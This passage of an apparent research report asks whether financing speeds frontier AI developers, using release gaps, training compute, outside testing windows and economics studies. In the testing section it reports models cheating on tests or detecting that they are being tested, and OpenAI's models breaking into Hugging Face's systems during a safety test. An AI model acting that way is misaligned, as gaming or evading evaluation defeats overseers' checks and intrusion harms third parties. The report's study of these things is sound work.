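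Anthropic's record shows how much the choice of rule matters. Between Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, a table of release dates from Epoch AI includes ten Anthropic models with different names. Some are smaller, cheaper models called Sonnet and Haiku. The following averages come from those dates, split at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025:

| What counts as a release | Models | Average gap, whole period | Before 24 November | After 24 November |
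|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every named model | 10 | 43 days | 47 days | 39 days |
| Opus and Fable models only | 7 | 64 days | 93 days | 49 days |
| A new whole version number | 2 | 383 days | none | none |

The gaps between Anthropic's releases shortened by about 15 percent after November 2025 if every model counts, and almost halved if only the largest models count. A researcher could therefore choose the rule that supports their view of whether easier money sped Anthropic up. A stricter rule would count only models that beat every earlier one. At most one of the ten did so on Epoch AI's capability index. That was Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored slightly higher.

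The remedy is to choose a definition before looking at the financing data, and then to repeat the analysis with other definitions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* ran a similar check on a different question. It prepared its data in four ways, including one that kept only record-setting models and one that kept only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

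Another approach is to measure how long each model stays on top. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI figures showing that the lead on the capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year. Minor updates inflate this measure less than they inflate release counts, since a model has to beat its rivals to count. But a short lead may only mean that the developers have become more evenly matched, which could happen even if none of them were working especially hard.

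#### Why developers release more often

SwiftAlerts made its count to check an observation by Ethan Mollick, a commentator on AI. Mollick argued that if AI can improve itself even a little, companies that have such AI should release products faster, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to SwiftAlerts, Anthropic's engineers use the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its assistant, Codex, in the same way. Better tools then shorten the work on the next model, regardless of what the developer paid for capital.

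There is some direct evidence of this. Epoch AI found that people who contribute code to Codex completed a very demanding piece of work on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that by October 2026 the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Neither figure can be converted into days saved between releases, but both make it unlikely that haste alone explains the shorter gaps.

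SwiftAlerts also lists more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often as possible causes, and its count does not show which of them is responsible. The two developers it finds accelerating have popular coding tools, and they are also the two that have relied on outside money instead of profits from an older business. Mollick's explanation and the capital-accelerant hypothesis therefore both predict that these two would accelerate.

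Meta is a useful check because it has had plenty of cash and long gaps between major models. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) describes Muse Spark as Meta's first major model since the company reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. SwiftAlerts in June and Segreto in July both wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4, which leaves out Muse Spark. The omission is hard to justify because Muse Spark scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Including it would raise Meta's rate from zero to one frontier model a year.

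Even with that correction, Meta went a year between major models when it could easily afford to release more, so cash alone is clearly not enough for frequent releases. The hypothesis could still be true, since a poorer Meta might have taken even longer. The case also exposes a weakness in the measure, which can't distinguish a company that spends a year rebuilding its AI division to catch up from one that has lost interest.

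#### How soon cadence could respond to money

A developer with a finished model can bring its release forward by weeks as soon as its finances change, but extra money for staff and chips takes months or years to produce more models. A single funding round could therefore affect the pace of releases twice. The two effects might be opposite if a company short of cash rushes out what it has and then has less to release later.

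Random variation makes either effect hard to detect. The nine gaps between Anthropic's ten models range from 12 to 75 days, with a standard deviation of about 25. If a researcher compares the average of n gaps before a funding shock with the average of n gaps after it, the standard error of the difference is

25 × √(2/n) days

A change of ten days would be twice its standard error only when n reaches 50. At Anthropic's recent pace, observing 50 gaps between releases would take almost six years. Combining data from several developers would help less than it seems to, because developers make some releases in response to a rival's, and those releases are not independent evidence.

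### Training compute

Training compute has the longest and most consistent record of any measure of the race. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

That range is narrow, but it describes a trend over several years, and a funding shock lasts only a year or two. In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers a broader set of notable models, compute grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the last 27 months alone, the estimate was 4.4-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. If a credit squeeze cut annual growth from fivefold to threefold, training runs after one year would be 40 percent smaller than without it. The 27-month interval includes both rates,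 so even a change this large could not be detected in the data.

Estimates have also become harder to make, because companies disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition added new questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so greater secrecy does not account for the whole fall. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models.

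Outsiders can still estimate compute from other clues, such as how many chips a developer used and for how long, but they have to guess what fraction of the chips' top speed the developer achieved. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, and that range alone changes the estimate by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's table has estimates for several Chinese models that anyone can download, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

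The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run a year later would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷. Either growth has slowed, or some company has trained a model that large and outsiders have not been able to estimate its compute. These two explanations have opposite implications for a test of whether money affects training.

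#### When racing reduces compute

A developer in a hurry may also train with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes what seems to have been such a case. Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text (pre-training) and then teach it to reason and follow instructions (post-training). From about September 2024, new methods made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a company that had needed to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance while cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million.

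OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably chose the smaller model because of this pressure. Epoch AI relies on estimates, not on an account from OpenAI, but if it is right, competition made the measure fall. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

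Training compute is also an unreliable way to compare how hard different companies are racing. By Epoch AI's figures, which it labels speculative, xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher on the capability index. That gap is poor evidence that xAI was racing eight times as hard as OpenAI.

The measure also leaves out most of the developers' effort. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. A developer that divided its spending as OpenAI did could cut its research compute by a third without changing its final training runs. Total compute spending includes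 the experiments, but it also rises when customers use the models more. According to Epoch AI, it was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI late in 2026.

#### Longer runs and slow construction

Some of the growth in training compute comes from cheaper computation rather than bigger budgets. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance every year. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore increase its training compute by about half each year.

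Developers have also let their training runs go on for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier models spend in training has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the total growth since 2018. This cannot continue for long, because a run that starts early is stuck with old chips and old methods. If progress in chips and algorithms continues at a rate g, the value of a run that lasts T years and must finish on a given date is proportional to

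T × e^(−gT)

A longer training run does more computation but uses older algorithms and chips. The best length is 1/g years, where g is the continuous annual rate at which algorithms and chips together improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold combined. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length 8.6 months. On current trends, developers will reach that length around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. After that, growth in training compute may slow even if money stays cheap.

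The slowest step between a loan and a trained model is construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. The fastest project is xAI's Colossus 2, which is planned to take 12 months. These dates come from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of building work. Training can't start until the racks and network are installed, so Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of a roof and first operation where it has no better information.

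If training takes another eight or nine months, the first model to use a whole new gigawatt site appears nearly three years after construction begins. A developer can start training sooner by using part of the site or renting chips from a neocloud. But the supply of chips to rent is limited in the short run, so some of the chips one developer rents would otherwise have gone to another, and total training compute changes little.

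The credit tightening of 2026 might therefore not affect frontier training runs much until 2028 or later. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, runs will already have stopped getting longer by then. Either this or tighter credit could explain a slowdown in growth at that point.

### Testing windows

The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release. Unlike the other two measures, it measures something developers give up when they hurry. A developer can shorten it without building anything new, even for a model that already exists, so a change in funding could affect the next release.

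The difficulty is the data. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and evaluators have made public. METR, which also produces the time-horizon figures, tests what models can do without human help. The British and American governments have their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and SecureBio tests for biological dangers.

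| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access four weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
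| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, researched this list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The list includes only models with a published testing duration, and many others went through outside testing of unknown length. If companies prefer to publish their longer windows, the list overstates the typical window. Testing time can also be counted in several ways. An evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may have fewer than seven days to work on it, and the version it receives may differ from the one customers get. For o3, OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for what seems to have been the same work.

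#### Have months become days?

The best-known evidence that testing has shrunk is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days with o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news summary of the report, says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and covered testing by both OpenAI's staff and outside groups.

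This is the most direct testimony that competition shortened testing, but the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the trend. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, when there was no comparable product on sale. miclchen's other entries show that testing periods were already short in 2024. For example, METR had access to o1-preview for six days that September.

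The trend reverses for a while if the evaluator and the developer stay the same. METR's work on OpenAI's models lasted 6 days for o1-preview, 7 for GPT-4.5, two to three weeks for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, before falling to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had weeks with o3, while other testers had days, according to the Financial Times. Whether testing time appears to have collapsed or improved therefore depends on whether the evidence comes from those other testers or only from METR's reports.

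Anthropic's record points the other way. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, had eight days with Opus 4.5 and then only three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed significant time to develop the experiments.

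By July 2026, testers were making the same complaint about more than one developer. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they got days where they had once had weeks. Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they cannot make up for lost days by running more tests at once. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which obliges evaluators to stay on good terms with them. This also affects the evidence, because an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to complain publicly about a short testing window.

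The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has data on more developers. It recorded the longest continuous access each gave an outside evaluator, which was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for Grok 4. It found no mention of outside testing for the flagship models of Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The companies themselves supplied several of the answers, and xAI did not name the evaluators who had more than five weeks with Grok 4. A developer can also easily raise its maximum by giving one evaluator early access while the rest wait.

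#### Windows can shrink for other reasons

OpenAI responded to the Financial Times by pointing to automated tests, which get through more work in a day. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If automated tests do the same job in less time, a shorter testing period reflects higher productivity rather than less thorough testing. But evaluators told Axios that testing was getting harder. Models increasingly cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested, and benchmarks that still challenge them cost much more to build and run. Better tools may explain part of the fall in testing time, but to explain all of it they would have to save more time than these new difficulties add.

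Smaller releases also need less testing. If a developer replaces one large update a year, with a 20-day testing window, with four small ones that get 5 days each, the window per release falls by three quarters, but evaluators still have 20 days a year. By Segreto's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic now release a major model about once a month, so a four-week window before each one would take up nearly the whole interval. A fair comparison has to match models that represent similar advances.

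Some testing may move earlier in development. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should examine models before they are finished, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. If developers follow this advice, the time between completion and release might shrink while total outside testing grows.

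#### Rules that set testing time

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a fixed standard for evaluation time. In the passage that miclchen quotes, it calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for the majority of serious risks and evaluation methods. The technical standard AEF-1 says that evaluators often need the same period for substantially new systems. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

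METR got its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August. Every other window in the table was shorter. This suggests that outside evaluators usually have well under half the time that the code considers appropriate, and sometimes less than a fifth. It doesn't prove that developers broke the code, because their own staff may have tested the models for longer.

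On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up voluntary early access to AI models for the US government. Developers can give officials a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. R&D World reports that officials cut this period from 90 days to 30. A classified test of a model's hacking ability determines whether the order covers it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

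If developers take part, testing windows and release gaps could both lengthen in the second half of 2026 for a reason unrelated to money. The order came only weeks before the market shock of July, so a researcher who compared windows before and after the shock might conclude that scarcer capital had made developers more cautious, when the order was the cause. Models the order does not cover would make a useful comparison group, but the test that determines which models are covered is classified.

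Restricted releases make the testing window even harder to measure. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some of their most capable models only to approved partners at first. The measured window can be months longer if it ends at public release rather than when partners get the model, and the same choice affects measured release cadence.

### Telling haste from productivity

Testing windows separate racing from mere productivity better than the other two measures. A simple way to see why is to divide the gap between releases into the time a developer spends building the model, B, and the time it leaves for outside testing, W:

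Gap = B + W

Suppose the gap falls from 60 days to 40 because coding agents cut B from 50 days to 35 and the developer cuts W from 10 to 5. Better tools then account for 15 of the 20 days saved, and haste for at most 5. Release cadence measures only the total, and training compute measures neither part. The division is imperfect because a developer can also save building time by skipping internal checks, which outsiders do not see, and because work on successive models overlaps.

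The testing window is a much better measure in principle than it is with the data available now. A study of funding would need to follow the same evaluator at the same developer across models of similar novelty, and record how much of the planned testing the evaluator finished. Better tools might let an evaluator finish in fewer days, but they don't explain why one would run out of time before it could reach a judgement. Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 is informative for that reason.

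## Evidence from other industries on money and innovation

Economists who study other industries face the same confounder, because better prospects attract both money and research. But those industries have thousands of firms and have been through several booms and busts, so researchers could look for changes in funding that had nothing to do with technology. Most of their studies measure the effect of funding on innovation, as measured by research spending or patents. Far fewer measure whether funding makes firms compete harder, which is what the capital-accelerant hypothesis is about.

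### A change in pension rules

Before 1979, American pension funds put little money into venture capital because their managers feared breaking a legal duty to invest prudently. That year the Department of Labor clarified that the duty allowed such investments, and pension funds then invested more. The department was not responding to any new invention, so the change is a good natural experiment.

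Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, studied patents in twenty American industries over three decades. Industries patented significantly more when their venture capital funding grew. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3 percent of what companies spent on research and development (R&D), but they estimate that it may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. The innovation-policy group SSTI quotes their conclusion that a dollar of venture capital was "about three times more potent" than a dollar of corporate R&D at producing patents.

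The weakness of the design is that the rule changed on one date for the whole country, so other national changes around that time could also explain the results. Congress had cut the capital gains tax the year before, and the personal computer industry was just starting. Comparing industries removes these influences only if they did not favour the same industries that venture capitalists did.

In a newer study of the same reform, Li (2025) digitised records of more than 450,000 American scientists and compared those with intangible specialties to those with tangible ones. The first group had more to gain from venture capital because banks can't seize ideas as collateral the way they can seize machines. After the reform, the first group formed 6 percent more businesses relative to the second, and as much as 26 percent more in subgroups such as scientists already named on patents. The effect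 was concentrated in counties where venture capitalists operated, which is hard to explain by a national tax cut, though new technology may also have been advancing fastest in those counties.

But patents are a doubtful measure of innovation. Hirukawa and Ueda, in *Venture Capital and Industrial Innovation*, confirmed the effect on patents and found that it grew stronger in the late 1990s. But they found no effect on the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Bloomberg BusinessWeek's *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?* describes research in which venture investment trailed productivity growth by two years, which suggests that the money may have followed the innovation. Lerner told the magazine that the relationship might not be so clear. Start-ups may patent more than other firms for the same amount of invention,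 perhaps to impress investors, which would make the 8 percent too high. But venture capital worth less than 3 percent of R&D could easily be useful without measurably affecting the productivity of a whole industry.

At best, this evidence shows that more money increased the amount of innovation, as measured by new businesses and patents. Patent counts do not show whether anyone hurried or cut corners to get the patents.

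### Start-ups in hot markets

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, asked how a flood of money changes the kind of company that investors back. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of each by the end of 2010. They then compared start-ups from busy quarters, when investors funded more new companies than usual for the period, with start-ups from quiet ones:

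| Average | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups getting first funding, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Value at stock market listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Companies that went public only.

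Start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often, but those that succeeded were worth more. If investors had simply become careless, the successes should have been worth less. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per start-up funded in busy quarters and $26 million in quiet ones. These averages do not account for the state of the stock market on listing day. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjust for it, the difference in value shrinks but remains.

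Busy quarters might also be times when riskier technologies become available. To deal with this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used as an instrument the amount that buyout funds raised five to eight quarters before a start-up got its first money. They chose this lag because venture funds take one to three years to invest what they have. Buyout funds borrow to buy established, profitable companies, but they share a source of money with venture funds. Pension funds and university endowments tend to decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, and both kinds of fund get a share. Venture funds therefore tend to raise more when buyout funds do, for reasons that should have little to do with start-ups' technology.

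With the instrument, a 10 percent rise in the number of start-ups funded raises a start-up's chance of failure by about 1.5 percentage points and the value of those that go public by about 4.6 percent. Successful companies also have about 2.3 percent more patents, and each patent gets about 1.7 percent more citations. Simple regressions without the instrument give 1.4 percentage points for failure and 2.1 percent for value. The instrument did not shrink these estimates, as it should have if better technology in hot markets had caused the pattern. It did shrink the estimate in the worked example at the start of this report.

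The exclusion restriction is still open to doubt. Buyout funds raise more when credit is cheap and share prices are high, and those conditions could affect start-ups two years later other than through venture funding. The sample of 12,285 companies is also effectively smaller than it looks, because the companies started out in only 80 different quarters. One result also depends heavily on the dot-com boom. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf leave out start-ups first funded in 1998 to 2000, their simple estimate for failure falls from 1.4 points to 0.6, while the estimate for value hardly changes.

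The same investors changed their behaviour as money became plentiful. The pattern remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's deals only with that investor's other deals, and it was clearest among the most experienced investors. In hot markets, investors also backed younger companies and shared deals with fewer partners. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews a growing literature on how booms change which firms get money and on what terms, regardless of the investment opportunities available.

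This effect is on financial risk-taking, where the danger is that investors lose their money, and that is different from racing. The proposed mechanism even gives start-ups a reason to be patient. Investors who expect others to fund the next round can back a long experiment, whereas when funding is scarce, the company must show results before its cash runs out.

### Share prices and research budgets

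Companies listed on the stock market can raise more money from selling new shares when prices are high. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, tested whether this drove the surge in American R&D in the 1990s. Their sample covers seven high-tech industries, including drugs, computers and software, from 1990 to 2004. They count a company as young for the first 15 years after its share price appears in the database. Young companies spent an average of 19 percent of their assets on R&D each year, twice the rate of mature ones. They also raised 27 percent of their assets by selling shares, while mature companies sold very few.

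Their method begins with a company that can raise all the money it wants. Such a company plans its research over several years, so economists can derive an equation that predicts next year's research spending from this year's. The equation already allows for the company's expectations, so adding data on share sales should not improve the prediction. It did not for mature companies, but for young ones both share sales and cash flow helped predict research spending. These effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s boom in R&D.

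The result depends on that equation capturing expectations correctly. A company that saw the internet coming might have sold shares and hired researchers for that reason, and if the equation missed part of its optimism, the estimated effect of share sales would be too large. Comparing young and mature companies helps, because both could see the internet coming. But young companies may have had better ideas for using it.

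*Equity Financing and Innovation* (Martinsson, 2009) applies the same test to about 700 high-tech companies in Britain and nine other European countries. At the height of the boom, newly listed British companies raised as much from new shares in a year as all their assets were worth at the start of that year. New companies on the Continent raised 70 percent of theirs, but only 9 percent in 2001. Share sales predicted R&D in Britain but not on the Continent. Martinsson concludes that stock markets finance research better than banks do. But the Continental companies had a boom in share sales too, so the result also shows that companies that raise plenty of equity do not always spend it on research.

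Two studies of investment in plant and equipment deal with expectations in other ways. *When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) ranked companies by how much they depended on selling shares, using measures such as cash and debt. Investment by the most dependent fifth of companies was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. A high share price can reflect good prospects at any company, so prospects alone should not produce such a large gap, unless share prices carry more information about the dependent companies.

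*Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?* (Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman, 2005) looks for a part of a company's share price that is unrelated to its prospects. When investors disagree about a company and pessimists find it hard to bet against it, optimists set the price. The paper therefore uses disagreement among analysts' profit forecasts as a sign of a bubble. Increases in disagreement raised valuations and led companies to issue more shares and invest more. However, analysts also disagree most about new technologies, which give companies new reasons to invest even without a bubble.

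All of these studies support the contest model's idea that extra money matters most to companies that cannot raise all they want. But they measure how much companies spent, and a company can spend more without trying harder to beat a rival.

### Interest rates and the length of the delay

Central banks usually raise rates when the economy is strong, so simply comparing rates with R&D is misleading. *Monetary Policy and Innovation* (Ma and Zimmermann, 2023) uses monetary surprises, which are changes in interest rates that economic conditions do not explain. After a surprise rise of one percentage point, R&D spending falls by about 1 to 3 percent and venture capital investment by about 25 percent over the next one to three years. Patenting in important technologies falls by up to 9 percent, two to four years after the rise.

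The fall in R&D is modest and close to the 6 percent drop in compute that the simple contest model predicts for a two-point rate rise. Venture capital reacts far more strongly. A study of only the patents from the year after a rate rise would find almost no effect, because research takes time to become a patent.

A rate rise also makes customers spend less, so these estimates mix the effects of scarce money and weak demand. Dogan and Ozturk (2026), in *Innovation, Financial Frictions, and Persistent Effects of Monetary Policy*, partly separate the two. They matched American companies' balance sheets to their loan contracts and compared companies that can borrow against their earnings with those that cannot. Unexpected monetary tightening reduced cash flow by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that both lost a similar amount of business. But R&D fell much more at companies without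 this kind of credit. In Dogan and Ozturk's model, companies with this credit borrow to keep funding research when their cash flow falls.

This is one of the better designs for isolating the effect of finance, because the similar fall in cash flow addresses the most worrying alternative explanation. But companies that can borrow against earnings are probably steadier in other ways too, and might have protected their research budgets even without the loans.

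### Does money make rivals compete harder?

*Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) comes closer to measuring rivalry because it tracks which companies gained and lost market share. It covers six American high-tech manufacturing industries, where nearly 2,000 companies went public between 1970 and 2004. By 2000, in five of the six industries, these newcomers had close to half of all sales and did more than half of the R&D. On average, the leading newcomers had each raised around $20 million in venture capital and then more than $1 billion by selling shares to the public. Newcomers' share of sales rose and fell with their share issues but not with other forms of finance. Brown and Petersen call their regressions descriptive, and the causation could run the other way, since a company that is winning customers can sell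 shares more easily.

When the Nasdaq boom made equity cheap in the late 1990s, newcomers' R&D rose sharply, then collapsed with share prices. If cheap money for some firms makes their rivals race, established companies should have raised their own R&D to defend themselves, but it apparently hardly changed. They may have responded in ways that R&D figures would not show, such as cutting prices or buying newcomers. Still, the boom's clearest effect was on the total amount of research and which firms did it.

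Frésard (2010), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, measures rivalry by market share. American manufacturers that held more cash than their competitors later took sales from them, especially when the competitors had trouble raising money. Since a company may save cash because it already plans to expand, Frésard also examined cuts in import tariffs, which exposed whole industries to foreign competition. Companies that held more cash before the cuts did better.

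Frésard's result concerns how much cash a company has relative to its rivals, so a boom that gave every company the same advantage would not help any of them take customers from the others. But booms are rarely so even, and one that mainly helps the weaker companies would narrow the gaps between competitors. We cannot tell from market shares whether closer competition also makes companies more reckless.

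Debt may have the opposite effect. In *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, Chevalier (1995) studied American supermarket chains that took on large debts through leveraged buyouts in the 1980s. When a chain announced a buyout, the share prices of its local rivals rose. Other chains were also more likely to open or expand stores in cities where indebted chains had a large market share. Investors and competitors evidently expected heavily indebted chains to compete less aggressively. This contradicts Brander and Lewis's argument, described earlier, that limited liability makes indebted companies more aggressive.

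The chains did not take on debt at random, and some may have chosen a buyout because they expected competition to ease. A supermarket buyout also replaces shareholders' money with debt and builds no new stores, so the chain has the same business and less cash to spend on it, whereas an AI developer that borrows to lease chips has more chips to use. Chevalier's finding applies better to the years after such a loan, when the developer has to make its payments whatever its rivals do.

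### Speed and quality in structural biology

Market share and research budgets are indirect signs of rivalry. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured haste directly in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

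The archive let Hill and Stein measure four things separately:

- **Potential:** how important a structure was likely to be, predicted from facts known before anyone had solved it.
- **Competition:** how many teams were working on similar structures at about the same time.
- **Speed:** the time between collecting the experimental data and depositing the finished structure.
- **Quality:** standard technical scores, such as how closely the proposed structure fits the data.

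The quality scores do not depend on how long the work took or how many people cited it, so a rushed structure could score well. But structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

The difficulty of working on important molecules is unlikely to explain the lower quality, because harder projects should take longer and these took less time. Hill and Stein also found that the link between a structure's potential and hasty work was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. This is good evidence that competition caused at least part of the decline in quality.

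The study contains no change in funding, but its findings are awkward for the capital-accelerant hypothesis. Potential in structural biology corresponds to capability expectations in AI. A more valuable prize was enough to attract rivals and make them rush, without cheap capital. If we observed only that AI developers had cut their testing as investment grew, the cause could likewise be a more valuable prize.

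#### The same approach on Hugging Face

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) applies Hill and Stein's framework to open AI models on Hugging Face, where developers adapt published base models and release the results as derivatives. Liu and colleagues chose the 100 most downloaded base models released in each month of 2024 and collected the derivatives that appeared within a year. After removing probable spam, they had 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models.

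For speed, they counted how many days after its base model a derivative came out. For competition, they counted how many derivatives of the same base model appeared in the same week. They had no technical scores, so they used the number of likes each derivative had received from the site's users. They used the downloads of both the derivative and its base model as stand-ins for potential.

Liu and colleagues estimate that waiting 90 days reduces a derivative's likes by about 9 percent, and that doubling the number of derivatives released in the same week reduces them by about 5 percent. When they analysed each month's base models separately, they found the drop from waiting in 11 of the 12 months and the drop from crowding in 10.

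Part of the first result may arise because Liu and colleagues counted likes on a single day, 3 February 2026, which gave earlier derivatives longer to collect them. A derivative released alongside a base model in January 2024 had about 25 months, and one released 90 days later had about 22. If likes arrived at a steady rate, the later one would have about 12 percent fewer for that reason alone. Adjusting for downloads, which also build up over time, should remove some of this bias, and likes probably come fastest just after release, which would make it smaller still. But the estimated penalty is small enough that the remaining bias matters.

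Hill and Stein found that rushed work in structural biology was of lower quality, but this study measures popularity. It found that early work on Hugging Face was more popular, which suggests a reward for hurrying but doesn't show whether hurrying makes the work worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that likes are not a technical or safety test. The time since the base model's release is also a poor measure of effort, because someone who releases a derivative after 200 days may have started work on day 195.

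### What carries over to frontier AI

Of these findings, the contrast between young and mature companies applies best to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money, as the young firms in these studies did, so the evidence suggests that a change in the supply of equity would alter their research budgets much more than Google's. That contrast may be fading now that most American hyperscalers have negative free cash flow. A company that has started to depend on lenders may respond to the supply of outside money as the young firms did.

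The sizes of these estimates do not apply to AI developers. The start-ups that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied raised an average of $5.5 million in their first round, or about $68 billion for all 12,285. Without adjusting for inflation, this is less than the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share sale, according to CBS News. Start-ups raising a few million dollars each can hire engineers and buy equipment without affecting wages or equipment prices. When a few AI developers raise tens of billions at the same time, they bid against each other for the same chips and researchers, so some of the money goes to higher prices and wages. An extra dollar should therefore increase research by less than in the older studies, at least until suppliers expand.

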